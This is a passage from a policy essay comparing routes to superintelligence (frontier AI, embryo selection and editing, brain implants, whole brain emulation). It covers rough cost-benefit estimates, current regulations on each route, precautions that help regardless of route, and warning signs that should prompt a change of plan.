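This calculation has little bearing on genetic enhancement, which an early start could bring forward by years. *New cause area*, a 2026 forum post, argues for funding technologies that let parents choose their future children's genes. A commenter objected that enhanced children would grow up too late to help if AGI arrived within 15 years. *New cause area* answers that bringing enhancement forward by ten years would still matter if AGI were 40 or 50 years away.

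The commenter's objection is decisive if the fast forecasts are right, but not if they are wrong. Suppose $1 billion brought the first enhanced adults forward from 2065 to 2055, and that there was a 10 percent chance of AGI arriving between those dates. Suppose also that the schedule had a one-in-four chance of holding, and that having enhanced researchers before AGI lowered the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points:

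0.10 × 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.0005

That is 500 cases in a million, 100 times the benefit of spending the same billion on emulation. All these inputs are invented, so the exact ratio means little, but the difference is large because the money gains ten years instead of two weeks. There is also a benefit only if enhanced people lower the risk. If they mainly sped up AI, the same calculation would give the size of the harm.

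Enhancement research would also give a long pause a purpose. A commenter under *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* argued that it would be unfortunate to win a pause and have no plan for using it. If early funding shortened the wait for enhanced adults from 35 years to 25, a pause with a 3 percent chance of collapsing each year would have a 47 percent chance of lasting long enough, up from 34 percent.

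The best hedge is therefore modest and concentrates on slow steps and on information. Planners could fund research on making eggs and sperm from stem cells, and careful trials of any method that might work in adults. In a reply under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen suggested that implants or signalling molecules could in theory be much faster than genetic methods. For emulation, preparing rules makes more sense than speeding up the technology. In *Whole brain emulation*, 80,000 Hours similarly favours research on how to govern emulation but is unsure whether faster progress would be good.

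### The rules each route faces today

Governments regulate the routes to superintelligence very unevenly. The strictest rules apply to editing embryos for a pregnancy, although AI is much closer to producing a superintelligence.

| Route | Main rules | Important gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heritable genome editing | Britain and China forbid it, and US law keeps regulators from considering trials | countries without a clear ban |
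| Embryo selection | Britain allows testing only for serious medical conditions, while the US has no federal ban on selecting for intelligence | parents can travel |
| Brain implants | regulators require evidence of safety and benefit for a medical use | later use by healthy people |
| Frontier AI | the EU and California require risk assessment or disclosure | no ban on building superintelligence |
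| Emulation | none written for it | the emulated person's rights |

In the United States, Congress has blocked trials of edited embryos since 2015 through a condition it attaches to the drug regulator's budget. Congress renews this condition each year and could end the block by leaving it out. After He Jiankui's experiment, China made it a crime to implant edited embryos. These laws would delay repeated editing but would not necessarily stop selection among unedited embryos.

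Implant companies need permission for human trials and have to show that the benefits justify the risks. A healthy person has less to gain than a paralysed patient, so approval for enhancement would be difficult to get. But once an implant is approved, American doctors can generally use it for other purposes, so a surgeon might offer it to healthy customers.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ calculations to assess serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. That threshold is ten times the level at which MIRI would ban training. California requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans. These laws require developers to manage the risks but allow them to keep making AI more capable.

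No major country appears to have a law written for emulations. In most places, a fatal scan of a living volunteer would legally count as a killing, so the first team would probably scan someone who had just died. European data protection law generally does not cover the dead, and no court has decided whether the resulting program would be a person or a company's property.

Even MIRI's agreement would be hard to apply to emulations. Scanning a brain is not a training run, but the emulation would keep learning while it ran. If inspectors counted that learning as training, an emulation that used between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ calculations a second would pass the limit of 10²⁴ calculations within 12 to 39 days. If they did not, the training limits would not apply, though the emulation's 20,000 chips would still have to be in a monitored facility. Governments should decide whether this learning counts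 as training before anyone runs an emulation that might have to be shut down.

### Precautions that help whichever route comes first

Better computer security is the clearest example. Someone who steals an AI model's files can remove its safeguards. Stealing an emulation's files would mean holding a person captive, and an attacker who took over an implant might be able to harm or influence its user. Companies can improve their security now, and the work would be worthwhile even if no superintelligence appeared.

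Limits on concentrated power are almost as widely useful. *Existential risk of misaligned intelligence augmentation* warns of an arms race in brain-computer interfaces, in which the first government or group to succeed could gain a rapidly growing advantage. 80,000 Hours is concerned that emulations could make a totalitarian government permanent. Requiring several independent institutions to approve the use of very large computing resources would help against AI and emulations. Courts, elections and a free press would help against enhanced people as well.

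Whistleblower protection is also useful for each route, because outsiders may first learn from an employee about a secret training run, an illegal embryo programme or an emulation kept against its will. Chip tracking covers fewer routes, since it can reveal a large AI or emulation project but not a fertility clinic's embryo programme.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes criteria for measures that governments can take while they are unsure whether to slow AI. Two of the criteria are that a measure should target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and that it should slow AI as little as possible. Security standards and whistleblower protection meet both. A halt fails the second because its purpose is to slow AI, so its supporters need much stronger evidence of danger.

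### Signs that should change the plan

Planners should decide in advance which events would make them move money or change policy, because governments react slowly. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. Useful signs are public, hard to fake and early enough to act on:

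- **AI is speeding itself up.** Progress keeps accelerating at a company whose staff and computing power have stopped growing. Long-term hedges would then lose most of their value, and security and an immediate slowdown would become more urgent.
- **AI is stalling.** For several years, the length of real work that AI can do reliably doubles less than once every two years, or investors cut their spending sharply. Donors should then put more into enhancement, and regulators should watch for AI companies turning to brain research.
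- **Embryo methods are becoming practical.** A laboratory breeds healthy monkeys from eggs made from stem cells, or a polygenic score explains a third of the differences in IQ when tested among siblings. Governments should then settle the rules before clinics begin.
- **Enhancement works in adults.** A controlled trial finds a large and lasting gain in healthy volunteers. This calls for the fastest change of plan, because experienced scientists could use the method within a few years.
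- **Emulation is getting close.** An emulated mouse learns a new skill and still has it months later, or someone orders thousands of brain-scanning microscopes.
- **A halt is failing.** A major country gives notice of withdrawal, large numbers of chips disappear from the records, or small permitted models begin to match the banned ones. Anyone relying on the halt to last a generation should then assume that it will not, and return to preparing for AI.
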